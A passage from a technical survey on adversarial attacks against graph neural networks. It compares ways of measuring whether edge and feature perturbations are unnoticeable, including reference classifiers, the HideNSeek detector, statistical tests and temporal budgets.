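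These results are consistent with over-robustness but do not establish it. A paper's own words may make its topic so clear that ten unrelated citations should not change the answer, just as a node with typical features at $K=5$ in the block model keeps its class after many edge flips. Cora-ML has no Bayes classifier to identify such papers. The attack was also weak by design, and the appendix's detailed plots show the result for whichever class needed the most edges. Better-chosen edges, such as those MiBTack finds, change a GCN's predictions on Cora after very few flips. A GCN can therefore be too sensitive to some edges and not sensitive enough to others.

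### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Some earlier work suggested that a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust. Suggala and colleagues argue that this conflict comes from the usual definition of robustness, which assumes that the true class stays the same under every permitted change.

In the block model, for example, suppose one node has two neighbours in class A and one in class B, and another has one in A and two in B. If their features are uninformative, the best predictions are A for the first and B for the second. But an attacker can turn the first neighbourhood into the second with two flips, by removing an edge to A and adding one to B. A model that must withstand any two flips has to give both nodes the same prediction, so it will be wrong more often than necessary.

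The conflict disappears if robustness requires the same prediction only while the true class stays the same. Gosch and colleagues proved this for a model $f$ that minimises

$$\mathcal L(f)+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f,g)+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{over}}(f,g),$$

where the three terms are the probabilities of an ordinary error, of a possible adversarial example and of a possible over-robust example. For any weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that are not negative, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier, so optimal robustness costs no accuracy.

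The theorem applies to a single new node that joins a graph in which every other node's class is known. The reference $g$ must be a Bayes classifier, and the models under consideration must include one too. The proof also assumes that ties between classes have zero probability. Under these conditions, a Bayes classifier has the lowest ordinary error, and the other two terms are 0 because the classifier always agrees with the reference. A model with a higher ordinary error could not make up the difference on those two terms.

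The result therefore follows largely from the choice of reference. It does not show that training a GNN will produce such a classifier, or that the usual GNN designs can represent one. Suggala and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for independent examples, such as separate images, and they note that the conflict returns if the reference is not optimal. Giving more weight to robustness then moves the model closer to the reference, including its mistakes. They also proved that the ordinary definition causes no conflict if the best prediction never changes within the permitted distance, but in the block model even a single flip can change it.

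Robustness in this sense isn't enough to make a model useful. Gosch and colleagues point out that a classifier could always pick the less likely class and have no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions cover only nodes the model classified correctly before the attack.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) recommends keeping the definition of robustness separate from the methods for estimating it. If an attack counts as successful only when the model misclassifies the changed input, a perfectly correct classifier has no adversarial risk. The more common definitions can assign that classifier a high risk, but the paper accepts them as possible approximations when the changed input's true class is unknown. An edge budget can be defended as the same kind of approximation, although the block-model results suggest that it is a poor one for nodes with few edges.

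### Real graphs have no known reference classifier

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the Bayes classifier for Cora or a social network, and researchers who had a perfect classifier would have little need to train a GNN. Tramèr and colleagues proved a related result for distances. They call a distance aligned with the truth if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify perfectly by comparing a new input with one labelled example from each class, so finding the distance is as hard as solving the classification task. This rules out a perfect distance, but not a cautious limit that forbids all harmful changes and some harmless ones.

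The meaning of "true class" is also unclear when an attacker changes only edges. In the block model, each node receives its class before it has any edges, and adding edges later does not change that class. The new edges change which class is most likely, assuming every edge is genuine. A classifier that allowed for tampering might give less weight to a sudden group of new neighbours and keep its old prediction for longer. It could then count as over-robust even though discounting those edges was reasonable.

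Whether the old prediction is still right depends on the application. If a fraudster befriends ten honest customers, the fraudster's true class stays the same, and a model is correct to keep flagging the account. But if a criminal takes over an honest account and starts dealing with other fraudsters, the account's class has changed, and a model that keeps its old prediction will miss the fraud. Gosch and colleagues suggest label propagation as a defence with this second case in mind.

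Asking people would not settle whether a change to the edges alters a node's true class. A librarian could name a paper's topic by reading it, without looking at its citations. If the librarian's answer defined the true class, no change to the edges could alter it, and a GNN could never be over-robust to edge flips, even if the attacker replaced every citation.

A search of papers from 2024 to 2026 found no reference classifier for a real citation or social graph. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closest in *AHSG*, with an attack designed to preserve classes. They assume that nodes of the same class share the part of a trained GCN's hidden-layer values that matters most for classification. The attack replaces each node's values with a weighted average over nodes of its class, choosing weights that mislead the later layers. It then searches for edge flips that produce roughly these values.

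To check whether the attacks changed the nodes' true classes, they used the same block model at $K=0.5$ with its Bayes classifier. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN and the share of nodes that the Bayes classifier assigned to the correct class both before and after each attack. EpoAtk and GraD are two other gradient-based attacks.

| Attack | GCN accuracy | Bayes classifier still correct |
|---|---|---|
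| None | 72.4% | 92.4% |
| Metattack | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| GradArgmax | 63.2% | 80.2% |
| PGD | 60.7% | 83.2% |
| EpoAtk | 59.7% | 77.4% |
| GraD | 59.3% | 78.3% |
| AHSG | 58.6% | 90.3% |

Four of the five older attacks lowered the Bayes classifier's accuracy more than the GCN's. AHSG lowered the GCN's accuracy the most, but lowered the Bayes classifier's by only about two percentage points. An attack can therefore do a lot of harm without changing the most likely class of most nodes, so requiring attackers to preserve that class would not make a GCN safe.

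Yuan and colleagues had no such check on real graphs, though. AHSG lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 82.3% to 64.6% by changing 10% of the edges, but nobody knows how many of the papers in Cora still belonged in their old class after the change. The hidden layer is a weak substitute for a reference classifier because it belongs to the same kind of model as the one under attack and may share its errors.

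Other kinds of data offer partial solutions. *TrustGLM* (2025) tests attacks that reword a node's text and measures how similar the new text is in meaning, to keep it close to the original. This does not measure whether a new edge changes the node's class. *NatGVD* (2025) attacks models that detect security flaws in graphs built from program code. It rewrites the code without changing what the program does, so vulnerable code stays vulnerable and the researchers don't need a reference classifier. A citation graph has no underlying program whose behaviour an attacker could preserve while changing the edges.

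## Scoring a change by how well a trained detector finds it

An attack can be easy to detect even if it doesn't change any node's true class. Jo and colleagues argue that attackers should measure noticeability with something a defender would realistically use, and that a defender would hardly trust a graph just because its degree distribution looked normal. They therefore trained a model to identify the attacker's edges and used its success as the noticeability score.

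They require that an attacker who lowers the score has to do less damage, and that even a few false edges raise the score clearly. They tested four existing measures: Nettack's likelihood-ratio test on degrees, and KS tests on degrees, clustering coefficients and homophily. On Cora, all four failed both requirements.

### Lowering the score but keeping the damage

Jo and colleagues call a measure bypassable if an attacker can greatly reduce the score while the attack stays about as harmful. To test for this, they ran PGD on Cora at attack rates from 4% to 20%. For each measure, they also built an adaptive attack that started with four times as many harmful edges as the budget allowed and kept those that raised the score least.

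The adaptive attacks lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. The attacked model's accuracy was at most 2 percentage points higher than under the original attacks, and it was lower than under the originals when the attacks were adapted to the clustering test or the likelihood-ratio test.

The likelihood-ratio test shows why this can be easy. It depends on the average log degree of the nodes that meet a minimum degree. In the 1,000-node example, where the minimum is 2, this average was 1.2130, and adding two edges between separate pairs of degree-2 nodes raises it to 1.2146. Suppose the graph also had some degree-1 nodes, which the test excludes. If the attacker also connected two separate pairs of these, four more degree-2 nodes would enter the calculation and lower the average to 1.2125. This is closer to the original value, even though the attacker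 would have added twice as many edges.

### Small attacks that score near zero

The second fault is that a measure can fail to detect an attack until it is large. Jo and colleagues collected PGD edges equal in number to 20% of Cora's edges and added them one at a time, always choosing the edge that kept the score lowest. The scores stayed near zero up to attack rates of 5–12%, depending on the measure. None became significant at the 0.05 level until the attack rate exceeded 10%, or about 530 added edges.

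This result fits the earlier findings of Hussain and colleagues, in which an ordinary PGD attack could change 7.5% of Cora's edges and still pass the KS tests on degrees and clustering. The result is less decisive against Nettack, because Nettack's own limit is far stricter than the 0.05 level. An attack could exceed that limit long before its changes became statistically significant in this experiment. The bypass result is a bigger problem for Nettack because it does not depend on where the threshold lies.

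A measure can have one fault without the other. If an attacker who changed 2% of the edges could cut the score from 0.9 to 0.3 without giving anything up, the measure would be bypassable, but a score of 0.3 might still be high enough to arouse suspicion.

### How LEO scores an edge

The replacement measure, HideNSeek, relies on a detector called LEO (short for "learnable edge scorer"). LEO takes the attacked graph and estimates how likely each edge is to have been in the clean graph. It combines three scores:

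- A GNN runs on the attacked graph, and LEO compares its results for the two ends of the edge.
- A second GNN does the same on an alternative graph, which LEO builds by connecting nodes with similar learned representations. This makes the score less dependent on the edges that the attacker may have changed.
- A similarity measure, such as cosine similarity, compares the two nodes' own features.

The final score for nodes $u$ and $v$ is a weighted average,

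$$f(u,v)=a_G s_G+a_S s_S+a_P s_P,$$

where $s_G$, $s_S$ and $s_P$ are the three scores. The weights $a_G$, $a_S$ and $a_P$ add up to 1. LEO calculates them separately for each pair of nodes, so similarity can count for more in some parts of the graph than in others.

LEO's training data doesn't mark which edges are false. LEO treats every edge in the attacked graph as a genuine example and an equal number of randomly chosen unconnected pairs as false ones. If an attacker has added 10% to Cora's 5,278 edges, about 530 of the 5,800 examples labelled genuine are false. To limit the harm, LEO leaves out the lowest-scoring edges in each round of training. It doesn't filter the unconnected pairs, because Cora has almost 3.7 million of them and very few would be edges the attacker had deleted.

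In effect, LEO learns to predict which nodes are likely to be connected, and an edge looks suspicious if it does not fit that pattern. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) had already used this approach in *EDoG*. They trained one of their models on small samples of the attacked graph, each covering everything within two steps of a node. When the attacker had added a single edge, more than 99% of the samples contained no false edge.

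Xu and colleagues also found that several false edges at one node can make each other look normal. If a paper with three machine-learning neighbours gains one genetics neighbour, the new edge stands out. If it gains three, half of its neighbours are about genetics, and each new edge seems to fit. So they added an outlier detector for neighbourhoods with an unusual mix of classes. It worked well for targets with more than ten edges, which were hard for the other models.

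### From edge scores to one number

HideNSeek summarises LEO's scores as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|E|\,|F|}\sum_{e\in E}\sum_{a\in F}\left(\mathbf 1[f(e)>f(a)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[f(e)=f(a)]\right).$$

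$E$ is the set of edges in the clean graph, $F$ is the set of edges the attacker added, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. If every edge in $E$ outranks every edge in $F$, the AUROC is 1 and the attack is as noticeable as possible. A random ranking scores about 0.5.

Suppose an attacker adds the edge 1–6 to the six-node graph of two joined triangles. LEO might score the six edges inside the triangles between 0.8 and 0.95, the new edge 0.4, and the genuine bridge 3–4 only 0.3, which makes the bridge look more suspicious than the attacker's edge. Six of the seven genuine edges score higher than the false one, so the AUROC is 6/7, or about 0.86.

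If the attacker also adds 2–5 and it scores 0.2, while the other scores stay the same, genuine edges score higher in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and the AUROC rises to 0.93. If 2–5 instead scores 0.99, they score higher in only six, and the AUROC falls to 0.43. The attack then counts as less noticeable than it did with one false edge, even though the graph has changed more. An attacker could lower the score by hiding one conspicuous edge among many plausible ones, although a defender who started with the most suspicious edges would find the conspicuous one just as quickly. HideNSeek therefore needs a separate limit on the number of changes, which Jo and colleagues keep when they define the attacker's problem.

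This scheme handles deletions less well. HideNSeek counts a deleted edge as genuine, and LEO scores the pair even though its edge is gone. If an attack only deletes edges, such as the bridge in the six-node graph, there are no false edges to rank, so the AUROC is undefined.

The paper's appendix also gives non-standard formulas for the two rates that make up the ROC curve. Under these formulas, the false-positive rate is always 1 for an attack that only adds edges, which would make the area under the curve 0. The reported scores are far from 0 and look like ordinary AUROC values, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

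Calculating the HideNSeek score also requires a list of the edges that the attacker added. A defender can run LEO on a suspicious graph and inspect the lowest-scoring edges, but cannot calculate HideNSeek without the clean graph. Researchers can therefore use the measure to evaluate attacks, but it can't be used to detect them.

### Tests on six graphs

Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other ways of scoring edges, including cosine similarity, simple models based on degree, clustering or homophily, and several GNNs. They used five attacks at a rate of 10% on three citation graphs, a social network of LastFM users (LastFMAsia), and two networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel). The table gives LEO's AUROC, with the best other method's in brackets. Structack could not add enough edges to Squirrel, and Metattack ran out of memory on LastFMAsia.

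| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | LastFMAsia | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random additions | 0.894 (0.824) | 0.926 (0.893) | 0.914 (0.826) | 0.931 (0.922) | 0.973 (0.970) | 0.976 (0.953) |
| DICE | 0.899 (0.834) | 0.942 (0.896) | 0.932 (0.847) | 0.941 (0.932) | 0.960 (0.944) | 0.938 (0.947) |
| PGD | 0.874 (0.809) | 0.931 (0.882) | 0.930 (0.881) | 0.853 (0.896) | 0.880 (0.943) | 0.926 (0.955) |
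| Structack | 0.941 (0.880) | 0.950 (0.886) | 0.965 (0.924) | 0.939 (0.929) | 0.968 (0.968) | – |
| Metattack | 0.894 (0.840) | 0.893 (0.886) | 0.856 (0.791) | – | 0.963 (0.958) | 0.970 (0.972) |

LEO came first in 23 of the 28 cases, including one tie. Its lead was largest on the citation graphs, where no other method scored higher. It detected every attack well, with a lowest score of 0.853. On Cora, Metattack's edges were as easy to find as random ones.

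LEO lost most clearly to other methods in detecting PGD's edges. On Chameleon, it scored 0.880 and ranked seventh of the twelve methods, while a simple model based on degree reached 0.943. On Squirrel, the degree model (0.951) and the clustering model (0.955) both beat LEO. Connected pages in these two graphs usually belong to different classes, and cosine similarity did little better than chance, so part of LEO had little useful information. But LEO found random edges in the same graphs very well, so PGD's edges probably joined pages with unusual degrees, which the degree model exploited more fully.

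The degree model wasn't reliable either. Against PGD on LastFMAsia, its AUROC was 0.25, so it usually rated the attacker's edges as more genuine than the real ones. Its scores were still informative, because a defender who knew to reverse the ranking would get an AUROC of 0.75.

Jo and colleagues also used LEO as a defence, removing the lowest-scoring edges before training a classifier. This improved the accuracy of an ordinary GCN and two GNNs designed to be robust, by up to 12.4% compared with the next-best filter. A defender would therefore have a practical reason to run such a detector, which supports using it as a realistic test of noticeability.

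They also applied the idea to node features. An autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input, scores each feature of each node. Against RWCS, an attack on features, it reached an AUROC of 0.77 on Cora at an attack rate of 4%, and 0.94 at 16%. A score based on Nettack's rule for unusual word combinations reached only 0.52 and 0.63 at the same rates.

### Sensitivity and bypassing compared

At an attack rate of 2%, HideNSeek gave considerable scores even to adaptive attacks, while the four statistical tests stayed near zero in most cases. Part of this difference comes from the scales. A KS statistic is 0 when two distributions are identical, but a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of about 0.5. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* explains that this baseline doesn't change when one class is rare, because the curve uses proportions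 within each class instead of absolute numbers.

An AUROC of 0.5 at a 2% attack rate would mean the detector finds false edges no better than chance, although 0.5 would look high next to a KS statistic of 0.01. HideNSeek's sensitivity depends on how far its score rises above 0.5. LEO's scores at a 10% attack rate were well above 0.5, so the advantage is probably real, but plotting both kinds of score on an axis that starts at 0 exaggerates it.

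To compare how easily an attacker can bypass each measure, Jo and colleagues generated PGD edges equal to 10% of each graph's edges. They added these once in random order and once in an order chosen to keep the score low. They then plotted the score against the accuracy of a GCN and compared the areas of the two curves:

$$\text{bypass rate}=1-\frac{\text{area for the adaptive attack}}{\text{area for the original attack}}.$$

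A rate of 0 means that the attacker gained nothing by adapting. HideNSeek had the lowest rate on every graph. On LastFMAsia, its rate was 85% lower than that of the second-best measure, the KS test on degrees. The paper gives the range over all six graphs as "0.38× to 5.75×" less bypassable. These figures evidently count only the excess over 1, because the KS test's rate on LastFMAsia was 6.75 times HideNSeek's. By the same calculation, HideNSeek's rate was about 28% lower than the second-best measure's on the graph where its advantage was smallest.

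The bypass rate also depends on the baseline. Suppose an adaptive attack lowered the AUROC from 0.9 to 0.5 throughout, so that LEO did no better than chance at finding false edges. If both areas extend down to 0, the bypass rate would be only $1-0.5/0.9$, or 44%, whereas a KS statistic that fell to its own baseline would have a rate of 100%. Measuring the AUROC from 0.5 upwards would make the comparison fairer and probably shrink HideNSeek's lead.

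The adaptive attack in this comparison was also limited, because it added the same edges as the original attack in a different order, so both versions ended with the same graph. In the earlier test on Cora, the attacker could choose from a larger set of edges, and HideNSeek's score also fell less than the other measures. That test is better evidence that HideNSeek is harder to bypass.

### Stronger adaptive attacks

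Failed attempts to bypass a measure are weak evidence for it if the attacks were weak. A simple search was enough to show that the four statistical tests are easy to bypass, and a better attack could only make them look worse. The result for HideNSeek rests on failed attempts, so a better attack could overturn it, as adaptive attacks did for several of the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested.

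The adaptive attacks on HideNSeek first chose edges for their damage and used the score only afterwards. An attacker could pursue both aims from the start. Tao and colleagues trained a node injection attack to mislead a model meant to detect injected nodes. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, also train their injection attack against a model meant to distinguish its output from real graph data.

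HideNSeek is also slow to use as a limit during an attack. Nettack's degree test takes almost no time, whereas LEO has to learn from the attacked graph, so an attacker who wanted an exact score after every flip would need to retrain it each time. This may discourage some attackers, but they could save time by training LEO once and reusing the scores.

Xu and colleagues allowed the attacker to use only the quarter of possible edges that their detector scored as least suspicious, and measured how much damage was still possible. The success rate of a single-edge attack fell from 47.5% to 7% on Cora, from 46.3% to 21.7% on Citeseer, and from 24.6% to 14.6% on a company's graph of transaction rules. The restriction weakened the attack but did not make it harmless. Jo and colleagues want a measure to enforce this kind of trade-off. Adding an edge also changes the detector's scores, so an edge that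 looked safe beforehand might look suspicious afterwards.

### Different detectors, different scores

An attack that one detector misses may be obvious to another. *LoReTTA* (2025) tested this with an attack on graphs whose edges appear over time, measuring how well four existing anomaly detectors found the attacker's edges. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged edges that are false and recall is the share of false edges that are flagged. The table shows the results for five versions of the attack on UCI, a network of messages.

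| Detector | Degree | PageRank | Cosine | Jaccard | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDAS | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| F-FADE | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| AnoEdge-L | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| AnoEdge-G | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

For the Jaccard version, scores range from 0.24 to 0.83. F-FADE was the best detector for two versions and the worst for the other three. *LoReTTA* nevertheless concludes that these methods cannot detect the attack, because most scores were around 0.5 and a defender would not know which threshold to use. But the chance level for a precision–recall curve is the share of edges that are false, rather than a fixed 0.5. The attack used a perturbation rate of 0.3, so if about 30% of the edges were the attacker's, a random ranking would score about 0.3.

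A more complex detector is not always better either. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (Lu and Yan, 2026) audited models that detect unusual whole graphs, such as molecules. Some tests rearranged a molecule's rings but kept the same numbers of atoms and bonds. Most of the 12 detectors in the structural tests missed many changes that simple counts could detect, so good results on standard benchmarks did not guarantee that a detector could detect changes in structure. Similarly, the degree model beat LEO on Chameleon.

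Lu and Yan also found that some published code used the test answers to decide which version of a trained model to keep. Over nine datasets, this raised the average AUROC by 5.12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with using the final version. LEO's training does not use the list of false edges, but using that list to choose LEO's settings or decide when to stop training could inflate the noticeability score in the same way.

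A low HideNSeek score is therefore evidence only that an attack is hidden from LEO, and other detectors might still find it. Researchers could run several detectors, including simple ones based on degree and clustering, and report the highest score. The PGD attack on Chameleon would then score 0.943 instead of 0.880.

### High scores and false alarms

A high AUROC does not guarantee that a defender could find the false edges in practice. Suppose an attacker adds 106 edges to Cora, an attack rate of 2%. A detector ranks 5% of the genuine edges as more suspicious than every false edge, and the other 95% as less suspicious. Its AUROC is 0.95. But 5% of Cora's edges is 264, so a defender who checked the 264 most suspicious edges would find only genuine ones.

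*Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of attacks on a surgical robot, makes the same point about its own detector. It uses the area under the curve to compare settings but warns that this measure "is not a deployment figure". The monitor makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about 16 false alarms an hour.

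For rare attacks, researchers can also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on the edges at the top of the list. *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation* (2026), on detecting intrusions from records of computer activity, uses both this area and AUROC for this reason. However, the precision–recall area changes with the attack rate even if the detector ranks edges equally well. AUROC is therefore better for comparing how well attacks of different sizes blend in, while a defender can use precision to judge how much checking a warning would involve.

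### Use since 2025

A limited literature search found no independent test of HideNSeek, and later attack papers have mostly used other measures. *PEANUT* still limits the perturbation's norm, and Ngo and colleagues compare attacks at budgets of one to five changes. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) measures structural stealth by how much the attack changes degrees and homophily, and also uses human ratings for the altered text.

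*HeteroBA* (2025), on backdoor attacks that inject nodes, introduces a "Stealthiness Score", a weighted sum of measures with default weights of 0.5. It says earlier work discussed stealthiness only qualitatively, although researchers had already proposed several numerical measures, including GraphFD for injected nodes and HideNSeek for edges.

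## Who is meant not to notice, and what can they compare?

A moderator who reads profiles, a statistician who compares degree distributions and a trained detector may not all detect a given attack. Not all of them have the clean graph for comparison. Some researchers care less about whether anyone notices the attack than about whether each node's true class stays the same. The table shows what each measure assumes.

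| Measure | What it compares | Needs the clean graph? | Single edges or totals? | Covers features? | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge budget | Number of flips | Yes | Totals, overall or per node | Only with a separate budget | Equal counts can change the structure very unequally |
| Likelihood-ratio test | Average log degree | Yes | Totals | No | Swaps that keep every degree pass |
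| KS tests on degree and clustering | Distributions over all nodes | Yes | Totals | No | Large changes to a few nodes pass |
| Degree assortativity | Degrees at the two ends of edges | Yes | Totals | No | Barely moves in a large graph |
| Homophily test | Similarity between nodes and their neighbours | Yes | Totals | Yes | Edges between similar nodes pass |
| DeltaCon | Influence between all pairs of nodes | Yes | Totals, with edges weighted differently | No | Slow to recalculate after each flip |
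| Eigenvalue distance | Eigenvalues of a graph matrix | Yes | Totals | No | Different graphs can have a distance of 0 |
| Edit distance | Flips needed to make the graphs isomorphic | Yes | Totals | Optional | Ignores two nodes trading places |
| GraphFD | Injected and original nodes | Yes, to tell them apart | Totals for each group | Yes | Ignores the number of injected nodes |
| Reference classifier | Each node's most likely class | Yes | Single nodes | Yes | Unknown for real graphs |
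| HideNSeek | Detector scores of original and added edges | Only for the final score | Single edges | Yes | Handles deletions poorly |
| Plausibility ratings | Texts at the two ends of an edge | No | Single edges | Yes, as text | Many genuine edges look doubtful |
| Limit based on normal change | Flips and the graph's own recent changes | Yes, at each time step | Totals per time step | In a separate version | Ignores which edges change |

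### One attack, several observers

*Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) calls Nettack "virtually undetectable" because its changes are so small. That may be true for an observer who tests only the degree distribution. But when Li and colleagues used a language model to rate edges, fewer than one in twenty of Nettack's edges on Cora were rated highly plausible.

BadGraph, an attack that changes both edges and text, shows a similar gap. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, which introduced it, derives a limit on how far the graph's overall homophily $H$ can move:

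$$|H(\hat G)-H(G)|\le C_1\Delta_E+C_2L\tau.$$

$\Delta_E$ is the share of edges changed, $L\tau$ limits how far the new wording can move a node's features, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend partly on the graph. The paper presents this as a formal guarantee of stealth, but an average over thousands of nodes hardly moves whichever two edges an attacker changes. Under Li and colleagues' model, BadGraph's edges were much less plausible than the genuine ones on all four datasets.

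Li and colleagues also tested a defense based on the ratings, which undid every edge change scored 1 or 2 out of 6 but kept the rewritten text. Several attacks then lost much of their effect on Cora, while S-GAP kept at least 85% of its successes. The filter made little difference on PubMed because few edges scored that low. Few of Nettack's and Metattack's edges there scored 5 or 6 either, so most must have scored 3 or 4. At those scores, a reader would have to decide how much doubt justifies removing an edge.

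Whether an observer notices an attack may depend on which nodes they check. *Blackknife* (2026) attacks graphs with several types of edge. Whenever it deletes an edge at a target, it adds another of the same type, so the targets' degrees stay the same. But the old neighbour loses an edge and the new one gains one, which a check of every node could reveal. The paper also acknowledges that the attack uses only each target's immediate surroundings and may not account for defences that examine more of the graph. Similarly, *Devil's Hand* found that the graphs before and after its attack looked more alike when it measured homophily at each node than at each edge.

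Researchers also disagree about how much the attacker knows about the observer. Mujkanovic and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence to find the defence's worst case. Ngo and colleagues, whose benchmark covers more than 453,000 experiments, left out attacks built to get around a particular defence because they assume neither side knows the other's model. They did test one attack with and without access to the defended model, and the results differed only marginally. But using a model's gradients is a weaker form of adaptation than redesigning the attack to get around the model's defence.

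Jo and colleagues made the broadest comparison found in a limited literature search for studies that apply several measures to the same attacks. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* checks a single attack with several measures of structure and text. These studies used benchmark graphs. Records of attacks on working platforms would be better evidence of which checks real attackers have to pass.

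Researchers could test whether the choice of observer matters by giving the same mixture of clean and attacked graphs to human analysts, statistical tests and trained detectors, and allowing each the same rate of false alarms. If all three detected the same attacks, researchers could rely on whichever is easiest to use. If they detected different ones, an attacker would have to specify the observer before calling an attack unnoticeable.

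### Yesterday's graph as a baseline

Almost every measure in the table needs the clean graph, but a defender may not have it. If a company collects a graph from the web after someone has tampered with it, the company has never seen the original. It could still use a detector such as LEO to rank the edges by how suspicious they are.

In a network that changes over time, the defender can keep earlier copies. These also differ from today's graph for ordinary reasons, so the question becomes whether the latest change is unusual. In 2023, Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues, in *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*, turned this into a limit on the attacker. If $A_t$ is the adjacency matrix at time $t$, the attacked version $\hat A_t$ must satisfy

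$$\|\hat A_t-A_t\|_1\le\epsilon\,\|A_t-A_{t-1}\|_1.$$

The left side counts the attacker's changes, and the right side is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the graph's own changes since the previous snapshot. If an email network gains or loses 200 edges in a week and $\epsilon=0.1$, the attacker may flip 20 edges. In a quiet week with ten changes, the attacker may flip only one. An ordinary budget would let the attacker make all its changes in the quiet week and cause an obvious spike.

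An observer compares two weekly snapshots, and the attacker can alter both. The change the observer sees can therefore differ from the real change by as much as the two weeks' flips combined. If 200 edges really change each week and the two weeks' flips total 40, the observer would see between 160 and 240 changes. Sharma and colleagues also proved limits on the average change, but their upper limit includes twice the average number of edges. For a network of 10,000 edges, it would allow more than 20,000 changes a week.

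Their lower limit does not hold when $\epsilon$ is above 0.5, although their experiments went up to 0.9. At 0.9, the formula gives an average change of at least 80% of normal. But suppose the same 200 edges disappear one week and return the next. An attacker could remove half of them when they are present and add the other half when they are absent. The network would then appear not to change at all, which an observer might find as strange as a spike.

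Sharma and colleagues tested the attack on three models and compared how much each model's internal representation of the network changed between snapshots, with and without the attack. The difference was statistically significant in 40 of 117 combinations of model, dataset and $\epsilon$. It was never significant for DySAT, and it became significant for EvolveGCN once $\epsilon$ reached 0.2 or 0.3. These results support the limit when $\epsilon$ is small. But the test compares averages, and a detector that looks for a single odd week might do better. Sharma and colleagues also warn that the limit may not protect an attacker against detectors that look at how often events occur.

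The limit also lets the attacker choose which edges to change. If it covers the whole network, all 20 flips could involve one account that normally gains one contact a week. Applying the limit to each account's changes would prevent this.

In the main version of the attack, the attacker knows how the network later developed and alters all the past snapshots together. A defender who had saved last month's snapshot could compare it with the altered one and see the changes. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested an online version, in which the attacker has to change each snapshot as it appears and cannot revise it later. The online attack was often nearly as damaging, and it is the more realistic test against an observer who keeps records.

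Other networks record the exact time of each edge. *Spear and Shield* (2023) draws the times of false edges from the distribution of the genuine ones, so that false messages don't cluster at an hour when hardly anyone writes. *LoReTTA* does the same and also requires both accounts to have been active around the chosen time, which rules out a message from an account that has been silent for months. *LoReTTA* also matches each node's degrees before and after the attack. By contrast, *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025) links stealth over time mainly to making few, effective changes.

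Researchers could easily test how much old copies of a graph help a defender. They could run a detector on a network with dated edges, once with only the current graph and once with earlier snapshots as well, and compare how many false edges it finds in the same number of checks. If the snapshots help a lot, an attack that went undetected in a test without them may be caught by a defender who keeps old copies.

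### Attackers who control only some nodes

All these measures restrict what the attacked graph looks like. A real attacker may be restricted more tightly by being unable to log in to most of the accounts. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) argued that an attacker on a social network usually controls a few bot accounts and is unlikely to control any celebrity's. The paper let the attacker alter 1% of the nodes, but none of the 10% with the most edges (30% in a stricter version). The attacker could not see the model's parameters or predictions.

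Instead of changing edges, the attacker adds the same small vector to the features of every chosen node. The difficulty is choosing the nodes. Ma and colleagues score each node $i$ by

$$I_i=\sum_j\left[M^L\right]_{ji},$$

where $M$ holds the probabilities of moving from one node to another in a single step of a random walk, which may also stay where it is. The score is high if many walks of $L$ steps end at $i$, because such a node influences many others in a GNN. In the six-node graph of two joined triangles, with one-step walks, node 3 at the end of the bridge scores 1.17 and node 1 scores 0.92. The final method also avoids choosing nodes that influence the same targets.

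Limiting which nodes an attacker can change reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. On Cora, changing the features of 1% of the nodes (27 papers) lowered the accuracy of a seven-layer GNN from 86.2% to 52.7% when the top 10% of nodes were off limits, and to 59.1% when the top 30% were. The accuracy of a two-layer GCN, in which each node influences fewer others, fell only from 85.6% to 78.5% and 80.7% under the same limits. Ma and colleagues did give the attacker some help by using the model's gradients to choose which features to change, as a substitute for knowledge of the subject.

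An attack can satisfy this restriction and still be obvious. If a feature records only whether a word is present (1) or absent (0), adding or subtracting 1 can produce a 2 or a −1, which a simple range check would find. Jo and colleagues call such attacks blatant.

An attacker's access can also depend on their position in the network. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* lets each attacker change only the part of the graph within a set number of steps of their own node. A fraudster could then rearrange transactions among nearby accounts but not among distant ones.

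It is an open question whether limits on access or on noticeability restrict attackers more, and the answer probably differs between platforms. Researchers could test this by running the same attack with neither limit, with each one alone, and with both. If a noticeability limit barely weakens an attacker who already controls only 27 nodes, a benchmark for that platform should concentrate on access.

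### Tasks with a computable answer

Mujkanovic and colleagues treat unnoticeability mainly as a way to ensure that the right answer has not changed. On some tasks, researchers can guarantee this directly. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) does this for two classic problems.

The first is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, the formula

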